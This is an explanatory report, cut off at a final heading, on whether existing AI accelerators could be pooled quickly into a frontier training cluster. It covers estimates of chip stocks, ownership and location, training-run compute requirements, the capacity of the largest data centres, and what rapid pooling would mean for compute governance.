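# Could Existing GPUs Be Pooled Quickly into a Frontier AI Training Cluster, and What Would That Mean for Compute Governance?

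## What would pooling GPUs mean, and why do governments count computing power?

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks require. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, but Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips do similar work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. Compute governance, the practice of steering AI through the computing power it uses, relies on the fact that sites able to hold so many chips are easy to notice and usually slow to build.

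Most accelerators, though, are not training the leading models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the computing power running in data centres at the end of 2025. The rest ranks posts and advertisements, serves cloud customers, or trains and runs smaller companies' models. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative and expects the share used by OpenAI and Anthropic to grow.

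Even at the leading companies, the training run that produces a released model takes a modest part of the computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and abandoned models. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending. Research itself used only about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, and serving users took the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

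Many accelerators are already installed, but only a small share of them are working on a frontier-scale run, meaning a training run about as large as the biggest of its day. Could their owners, or a government, switch enough of them to one such run within weeks or months? Putting existing accelerators to work on a single run is called pooling, and the resulting sudden rise in one project's computing power is called a surge.

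### Measuring chips and training runs

Computing power is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it takes, and the speed of a chip is the FLOP it can perform per second. Since accelerators differ widely in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100e value by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because the major labs now widely use it both to train and to run models.

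Peak speed is a figure on a specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of it that goes into useful training arithmetic, and it can be low: Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for the early stages of training on the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to its neighbours. An H800 therefore counts as a full H100e and may deliver rather less. The three quantities fit together simply:

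time to train = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

For example, *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a set of notes to a draft treaty against artificial superintelligence, considers 16 H100s running at 50% utilisation. Each chip has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so together they would complete a training run of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take two years.

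On paper, 1,600 chips would bring those two years back down to a week. That holds only if utilisation stays at 50% with a hundred times as many chips, and keeping it there is the hard part of pooling hardware. The total H100e across a continent is easy to add up, but it doesn't show how much of the combined peak a single training run could use.

### Why chips in a training run must keep exchanging results

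Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference. Requests do not depend on each other, so a provider can run separate copies of the model on small groups of chips in Virginia and Singapore. Much of the world's AI work can therefore run in scattered data centres.

Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, works differently because every chip helps adjust the same set of numbers, the model's weights. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the usual way of dividing the work, data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses a slice of the current batch of data to compute a gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the model's errors. The groups then exchange and combine their gradients, update every copy identically and start on the next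 batch. When a model is too big for one chip, developers also split its layers, or the calculations within a layer, across several chips, which requires further exchanges within each step.

GPUs training a model together have to exchange results many times. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer published its training details, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in batches of up to 63 million. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts this at roughly 235,000 updates. Each update has to cover all 671 billion of the model's weights. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if one part of the process is slow, the rest of the GPUs sit idle until it finishes. One poor connection can therefore slow a whole pool of chips to the pace of that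 connection.

Reinforcement learning depends less on fast connections between chips. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it takes up much of the chips' time. Epoch AI notes that the chips generating attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date, so they can keep working while new weights are in transit. Reinforcement learning now accounts for a growing part of what developers do to a model after pre-training. Accelerators too poorly connected for pre-training could take on some of this work, so the usefulness of a pooled cluster depends a good deal on which stage of training it is meant for.

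### Four kinds of pooling

People use "pooling" to mean at least four arrangements, and the obstacles to each differ too much for one answer to cover them all.

In a handover, a new user takes over a finished cluster, mainly through a contract, without anyone moving chips or laying cables. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the size as more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and the timing of access as "within the month". SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes the cluster as built for both training and inference. But the stated purpose of the deal was to serve Anthropic's subscribers, so it is good evidence that a very large cluster can be handed over in weeks and weaker evidence that the new user could start a frontier-scale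 training run on it that fast.

Multi-site training connects several large data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together. Microsoft has linked new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta this way, using some cable laid for the purpose and some bought years earlier. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the network also includes earlier generations of the company's supercomputers, which is relevant to pooling because those machines already existed. Microsoft owns the sites and decides what runs on them, but rival owners would need to build the links and also agree on who directs the work.

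Internet training spreads a run over many owners' machines, linked by ordinary internet connections. It depends on low-communication training, a family of methods in which groups of chips work alone for many steps before they exchange anything. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say that policy debates often confuse internet training with multi-site training. They use "distributed" for training across many sites under one coordinator and "decentralised" for training by a community without one. The distinction matters to governments because a multi-site run has a coordinator they can contact, while a fully decentralised run would not, although Kryś and colleagues add that no project had yet become fully decentralised. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pre-training runs done over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing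 power behind the largest models.

The last arrangement, relocation, means moving the chips to one place. It appears mostly in proposals for arms-control-style agreements, which aim to monitor accelerators rather than train on them. Under the draft treaty behind *Article V Chip Consolidation*, large data centres could stay where they are under inspection, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. According to the notes, authorities would probably locate the large sites in "days or weeks", but gathering the chips would take longer because the receiving buildings may need more capacity first. Someone relocating chips for a surge would have the same problem, since the chips can't be used until a building can power and cool them.

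Political proposals often combine these arrangements. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized countries coordinate their data centres to build frontier models together. They argue that inference costs grow with the number of users in each country, whereas training requires one huge outlay that no member could afford alone. However, much of the capacity they count is still planned or "within-reach", so the blueprint is largely a plan to build new capacity. Only the hardware already running could be pooled in the strict sense.

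### What counts as short notice

"Quickly" could mean days, weeks, months or a year. An owner might need only days to clear other work off a cluster already wired for training. The Colossus handover was on the scale of weeks. A period of months would also allow time to install hardware that manufacturers have sold but nobody has yet switched on. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and by late that year it said "within weeks".

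A year is a sensible outer limit, because over longer periods buying new chips matters more than redirecting old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of what existed in December had not yet been sold in January. Electricity also limits a surge. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the grid in the United States take over 55 months to process, so a surge on any of these timescales has to use sites that already have power or can generate their own.

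After gathering the chips, a developer also has to train the model. If assembling the cluster takes one month and training takes three, the model is ready after four. For anyone hoping to notice and respond, the important measure is the warning time, which runs from the first visible sign of the surge to the completion of the model.

### Why computing power attracts regulators

An AI model is the product of data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and the finished model are information, which people can copy at almost no cost and send anywhere, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues built the standard case for compute governance on this contrast in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

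They argue that large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. According to the notes to the draft treaty, sites with more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide. Computing power is also countable. A developer can work out the FLOP of a planned run before starting it, so a law can tie a duty to a compute threshold, which it could not do with the cleverness of an algorithm. The FLOP count is informative because the general performance of models has tended to improve predictably with the computing power used to train them, though it remains a rough proxy for what a model can do.

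Sellers and cloud providers can also refuse customers, which gives governments a way to withhold computing power. A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires, so rules binding a few firms can affect most of the world's supply. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments could use these properties to see who can build advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules against reckless development.

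They acknowledge the limits of this approach. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, and some dangerous specialised models need little of it. Controls also create incentives to evade them, put privacy at risk, and concentrate power in whoever holds them. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that training thresholds work as a first screen but are not enough on their own, because models now gain further capability from computing power used at inference.

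Pooling uses chips that customers already have, whereas supply-chain controls work on chips that have yet to be sold. Detection is better at finding buildings than at determining what happens inside them. Epoch AI's record of Colossus 1 is detailed enough to include the removal of chillers and the completion of a substation, but its figures for computing power and electricity are the same before and after Anthropic took over. The public learned of the new user because the companies announced it.

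Pooling also makes chip counts harder to interpret. Sastry and colleagues propose using public data on chips to estimate, among other things, each developer's current and future capabilities. Current holdings are a fair guide when accelerators change hands slowly, but if a developer can triple its holdings in a month by contract, the regulator also needs to know how many more chips it could obtain, and from whom.

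## How many AI accelerators exist, and who holds them?

Chip companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they sell, so any world total is an estimate. The fullest public estimate is Epoch AI's database of chip sales, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Huawei and AMD, an American company whose Instinct chips compete with Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Its breakdowns by owner and by user use the same data, so errors in the sales estimates affect them too.

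### From revenue to chips

Nvidia does not regularly report how many chips it ships, but it does report its revenue from AI computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from that revenue. Epoch splits each quarter's revenue among chip models based on Nvidia's statements to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For 2024, it assumed a price of $25,000–32,000 for the H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory. At those prices, $1 billion of sales would be about 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

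To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, each time picking every input at random from a plausible range. The median result is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% interval. In most of these intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

Nvidia has provided one good check on the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, both excluding China. The revenue model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Errors of about 15% or less are reassuring for a method that starts from revenue, although Epoch AI has better information about Nvidia than about any other company.

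Counting Google's TPUs takes an extra step because Google buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that reports its AI revenue without saying how much comes from Google. According to You and colleagues, Google paid Broadcom roughly $12 billion in 2025. They estimate what each TPU costs to make and add Broadcom's likely profit, which gives a price of about $12,000 for a TPUv7 and $4,100 for the less powerful v6e. The resulting estimate depends heavily on which version Google was buying at the time. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about profit margins and about when production switched from one version to the next. Its estimate of the computing power in TPUs rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

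The estimates for Amazon and Huawei are weaker. For Amazon, Epoch AI starts with two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi that serve Anthropic. They hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI assumes is around half of all Trainium2s. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 ranged from 200,000 Ascend chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI chose 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave much more detail, and because the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

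### The size of the stock

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published with the database in January 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million H100e. That total included Nvidia's figures only through late October 2025, when its financial quarter ended. The later estimate of 20 million covers all of 2025 and includes the upward revision for TPUs, so the difference of 5 million H100e does not represent a few weeks' growth.

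Physical chips have to be counted separately, since some accelerators are more than ten times as fast as others. The table below adds up the central estimates in Epoch AI's quarterly data as of the end of January 2026. The sales data for Nvidia and Google run from 2022 to about the end of October 2025. The data for the other companies start in 2024 and end in September 2025 for AMD and December 2025 for Amazon and Huawei.

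| Designer | Chips sold (millions) | H100e (millions) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Huawei | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | 0.9 |

Individual chips differ widely from these averages. Google bought about 2.4 million of its small TPU v5e chips, each with a fifth of the computing power of an H100, while one of Nvidia's B300s has two and a half times that of an H100. Computing power is therefore concentrated in fairly few machines. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems by the end of 2025 make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, so anyone trying to pool hardware would want those first.

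The stock has grown a good deal since then. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that buyers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s, it grew about sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2026, totaling 2 million H100e, or about two-thirds of the TPU total in the table.

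Epoch AI updated the sales database again on 24 November 2026. Sales were about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales have kept growing at the database's rate of 2.5 times a year, the total sold reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026 and will be near 50 million by the end of December. Epoch AI also found in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that rate to the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 gives about 42 million for September 2026, close to the first estimate. Both estimates are extrapolations and could easily be off by several million.

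### Sold chips and working chips

The database counts chips when they are sold, which is before they are in use. Nvidia may record revenue when it ships GPUs to a server manufacturer, which must then build the servers and deliver them to a data centre for installation. If this takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million. Epoch AI uses one quarter as its reference case but does not know the true lag. CoreWeave's installation times support the shorter lag, but they are measured from when CoreWeave receives the hardware, so they exclude the earlier steps.

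The lag matters this much only because the stock is growing so fast. About a fifth of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was sold in the last three months of that year. Based on the extrapolated totals, roughly 30–40 million H100e would be operational at the end of 2026, out of 50 million sold.

The chips in between have no users yet, so in a surge their owner could put them into a training run without taking computing power away from anyone. However, they are also the least ready to use, since many are still waiting for servers, installation or a finished building.

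### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was well ahead of the others, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of those H100e were in Google's own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the leading American owners.

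Assigning TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon is easy, but Nvidia's customers are harder to separate because Nvidia says only that its four or five largest bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using financial analysts' estimates and checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and around 9% each to Amazon and Google. Roughly a quarter of the world's stock, nearly 5 million H100e, belongs neither to the five giants nor to Chinese companies. Its holders include SpaceXAI, smaller cloud companies and many other buyers, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

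Five companies could in principle commit about 14 million H100e between them, but all except Meta rent out chips to other firms. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A count by owner therefore shows who could legally redirect the chips once existing contracts allow it, but not who is using them now.

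For users, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) combines company disclosures, spending on cloud services and studies of individual data centres. The best evidence concerns OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips using the specifications of the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI was probably renting. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

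| Developer | Central estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta own many chips but don't disclose how many their AI labs get. The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the operational stock if chips take one quarter to come into use and 51% if they take two. The five best-equipped labs therefore probably, but not certainly, use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The table leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Those chips would add roughly a quarter to each developer's total, but the developers do not control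 them.

How long such a large share stays outside the leading labs depends on growth rates. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A leading lab would then gain far less from a surge, because it would already be using most of what it could borrow.

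### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world, including Europe, received the remaining 18% or so. The estimate is based on customs records and domestic production figures, which show where chips are located, but their owners may be from other countries.

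China's 10% is about double the share that Chinese companies own in Epoch AI's other database, and smuggling probably explains much of the difference. The ownership figures include Huawei's chips and American chips that Chinese customers bought openly, but not those that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025. One method takes the alleged cases in indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100e, and scales them up on the assumption that most smuggling goes undetected. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, but the 90% interval for the combined figure runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

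China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, since 660,000 H100e would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Pooling every accelerator in China would have given the government only slightly more computing power than OpenAI was already using. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally permit, and neither estimate includes that capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100e in August 2026, used 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, and had a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Its Ascend chips also need more electricity for the same nominal speed, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e compared with 1.1 kilowatts across OpenAI's data centres.

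Horinger has not grown quickly either. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. Two more buildings came into use in May and August 2026. Epoch AI tracks the site through satellite images, checking for spinning fans on the cooling towers, or vapour above them, to tell whether a building is running. It cannot count the chips inside, so it estimates their number by multiplying each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy rate in the surrounding district. It expects the site to reach 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

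Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply as Huawei in 2026.

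### What an H100-equivalent hides

All these totals are based on each chip's peak arithmetic speed, which leaves out other things, most obviously memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an H200 has 141, yet both count as one H100e. The difference matters most for inference, because a chip serving users often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. Epoch AI has built a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to serve AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two fleets with equal H100e can therefore serve very different numbers of users, and their owners would give up very different amounts of business by switching them to training.

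H100e also leaves out most of the value of fast links between chips. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell GPUs in racks that join 72 of them with fast links, but customers can also buy them in servers of eight. The rated speed per GPU is only about 10% higher in the rack, but the rack is much better for training a model too large for one chip, because the chips have to exchange results within every step.

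H100e can also mislead because the 8-bit speed behind it may be a rate for integers or for floating-point numbers, which can represent a much wider range of values. Training generally needs floating point. Huawei's Ascend 910B reaches the speed used for its H100e value with 8-bit integers and runs at half that speed in 16-bit floating point, whereas an H100 can train in 8-bit floating point at its full rate. In a training run designed for 8-bit floating point, a 910B would contribute about half of what its H100e value suggests. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the newer 910C, so You and colleagues assumed that it was double the 16-bit speed.

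Software widens the gap between rated and useful speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. So the H100e figures for Horinger, and for China's domestic chips in general, probably overstate what the hardware could add to a training run.

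The database never removes chips that have failed or that their owners have retired, although You and colleagues put a typical lifespan at three to six years. This has little effect on the total, because old chips are slow and were sold in smaller numbers. Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, in 2022 and 2023, and together they equal only about 280,000 H100e. If all of them had already been scrapped, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by less than 1.5%.

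Other omissions make the count too low. It excludes Google's chips from before late 2022 and those of Amazon, AMD and Huawei from before 2024. It also excludes every other designer's accelerators, including those of Meta and of Chinese firms other than Huawei, though Epoch AI believes that the five designers it tracks account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU, is not listed separately, and its revenue is included in the H100 estimate. The count also leaves out gaming GPUs in people's homes. Some AI practitioners use gaming GPUs, but data centres rarely do.

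## How much of the stock would a frontier training run need?

Probably less than 1% of it. Roughly 30–40 million H100e are likely to be operating at the end of 2026, and the largest training runs known to outsiders would each occupy about 100,000 to 200,000 of them for three months or so. The estimate comes from the formula for training time, rearranged to give the size of the run:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

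### From FLOP to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 30% utilisation, one H100 performs about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to about 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. A run of that size needs about 100,000 H100e for 100 days, or around 0.3% of the operational stock. A run ten times as large needs about a million for the same period, or around 3%. At the end of 2025, when 12–16 million H100e were running, the two runs would have taken 0.6–0.8% and 6–8% of the stock.

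The 30% utilisation assumption fits Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for just over 100 days. Combined with the FLOP estimate, that implies a utilisation of about 29%. However, both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague", so both could be wrong for the same reason. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, at a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour.

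The number of chips needed depends a good deal on utilisation and the length of the run. The table shows the H100e needed for a run the size of Grok 4's and for one ten times as large.

| Utilisation | Length of run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 days | 73,000 | 730,000 |
| 30% | 100 days | 97,000 | 970,000 |
| 15% | 100 days | 195,000 | 1.9 million |
| 30% | 30 days | 325,000 | 3.2 million |
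| 15% | 30 days | 650,000 | 6.5 million |
| 30% | 270 days | 36,000 | 360,000 |

The most demanding case, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP finished in a month at 15% utilisation, would need only about a fifth of the operational stock, but that is more chips than any single developer was using at the end of 2025. Someone who needs to finish a run quickly therefore has far more reason to pool hardware than someone who can wait.

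Epoch AI calculates that a run longer than about nine months is a poor use of resources, because a developer who started later could use better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. The table therefore stops at 270 days.

The 30% in the worked example is a share of the H100's 8-bit peak, but some developers still train in 16-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs at half the speed. A 16-bit run would need to reach 60% of the chip's 16-bit peak to match the example. On Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, compared with twice as fast on an H100. Measuring a fleet of Rubin chips in H100e therefore considerably overstates its capacity for a 16-bit run.

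### The largest known runs

Training runs have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to occupy about 4,000 H100e for 100 days. It estimates that Grok 3, released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. When a developer discloses too little about a training run, Epoch AI infers the FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. On models with known training compute, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2.

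At least one later run was larger than Grok 4's. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that The New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations. A run of that size would take just under 200,000 H100e for 100 days, or about 0.5–0.7% of the current stock.

This is below the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run ten times the size of Grok 4 would have been expected around the end of 2026. Developers rarely publish these figures, so such a run may well have taken place, but GPT-6 Astra used only about twice as much computing power as Grok 4.

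Most of Anthropic's runs have been smaller still. Its chief science officer said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). As backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning. About 20,000 H100e could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the sizes of frontier models, replied in the thread that the statement covers only most of the models, and that Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

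### What one site can already do

Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e, the most of any data centre at the time. According to Epoch AI, the record has since doubled about every seven months. It passed to Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana (300,000 in June 2025), then to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, and by May 2026 to Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (760,000). Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates that milestone to mid-June, slightly earlier than expected, and by late November the site had nearly 1.5 million.

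The next table applies the same formula to the five largest sites as of late November, using capacity figures from Epoch AI and assuming 30% utilisation.

| Site | H100e | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 7 | 66 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 10 | 96 |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 12 | 119 |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | 13 | 127 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 13 | 127 |

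On paper, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in a week. About two dozen smaller sites in Epoch AI's data, each with more than 100,000 H100e by early June 2026, could each do it in 100 days. Matching the largest known training runs therefore doesn't require pooling data centres.

These times assume that the owner gives the whole site to one run and that all its chips can work together. But Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no network connects them. The biggest sites are also already in use. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters (weights) and one with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also pay to use part of the site. To use all of Colossus 2 for one model,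 SpaceXAI would have to stop its other runs and take capacity back from these customers.

Pooling starts to matter when a run is too big for one site. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 15 times the training compute of Grok 4. In 30 days, it could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, little more than twice the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. The whole operational stock could in theory deliver 300–400 times Grok 4's training compute in 100 days, but only if it sustained 30% utilisation, which depends on how well distant data centres can train together.

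If the trends continue, training runs will outgrow single sites, because the record for a site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year, while training runs grow fivefold. Developers can make up some of the difference by training for longer, but not for many years if the practical limit on a run is nine months. After that, they would have to raise utilisation or connect more sites.

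Pooling matters much sooner to anyone without a giant site. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, in northern China, had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. It could match Grok 4's training compute in about 75 days but would need two years for a run ten times as large. Finishing that larger run in 100 days would have taken about half of the accelerators in China at the end of 2025, and more than half if many were Huawei chips that fall short of their rated speed in training. A site with 32,000 H100e at Sines, in Portugal, would take ten months to match Grok 4's training compute.

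### The rest of the bill

These figures are for the final run, which accounted for only 10–23% of research and development spending at the companies Denain and Wu examined. If the same shares applied to Grok 4, the whole programme would have occupied roughly 120,000 to 270,000 H100e for a year. A programme ten times as large would occupy 1.2–2.7 million, or about 3–9% of the operational stock.

Developing a model can take more computing power overall even when the final training run is smaller. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more to develop in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

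Skipping early experiments can waste the final run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says these experiments are essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run. The same article reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had found. A newcomer who suddenly obtained 100,000 H100e might therefore train a worse model with them than an established lab would. A lab that had already finished its experiments could start the final run at once.

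Most of this extra work is easier to spread across sites than the final run. Experiments often consist of many separate jobs, and generating synthetic data is inference, as is much of reinforcement learning. Scattered data centres could run these jobs, leaving a large, well-connected site free for pre-training. Pooled hardware could therefore speed up a project even if the final run stayed on one campus.

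### Do better models still need giant machines?

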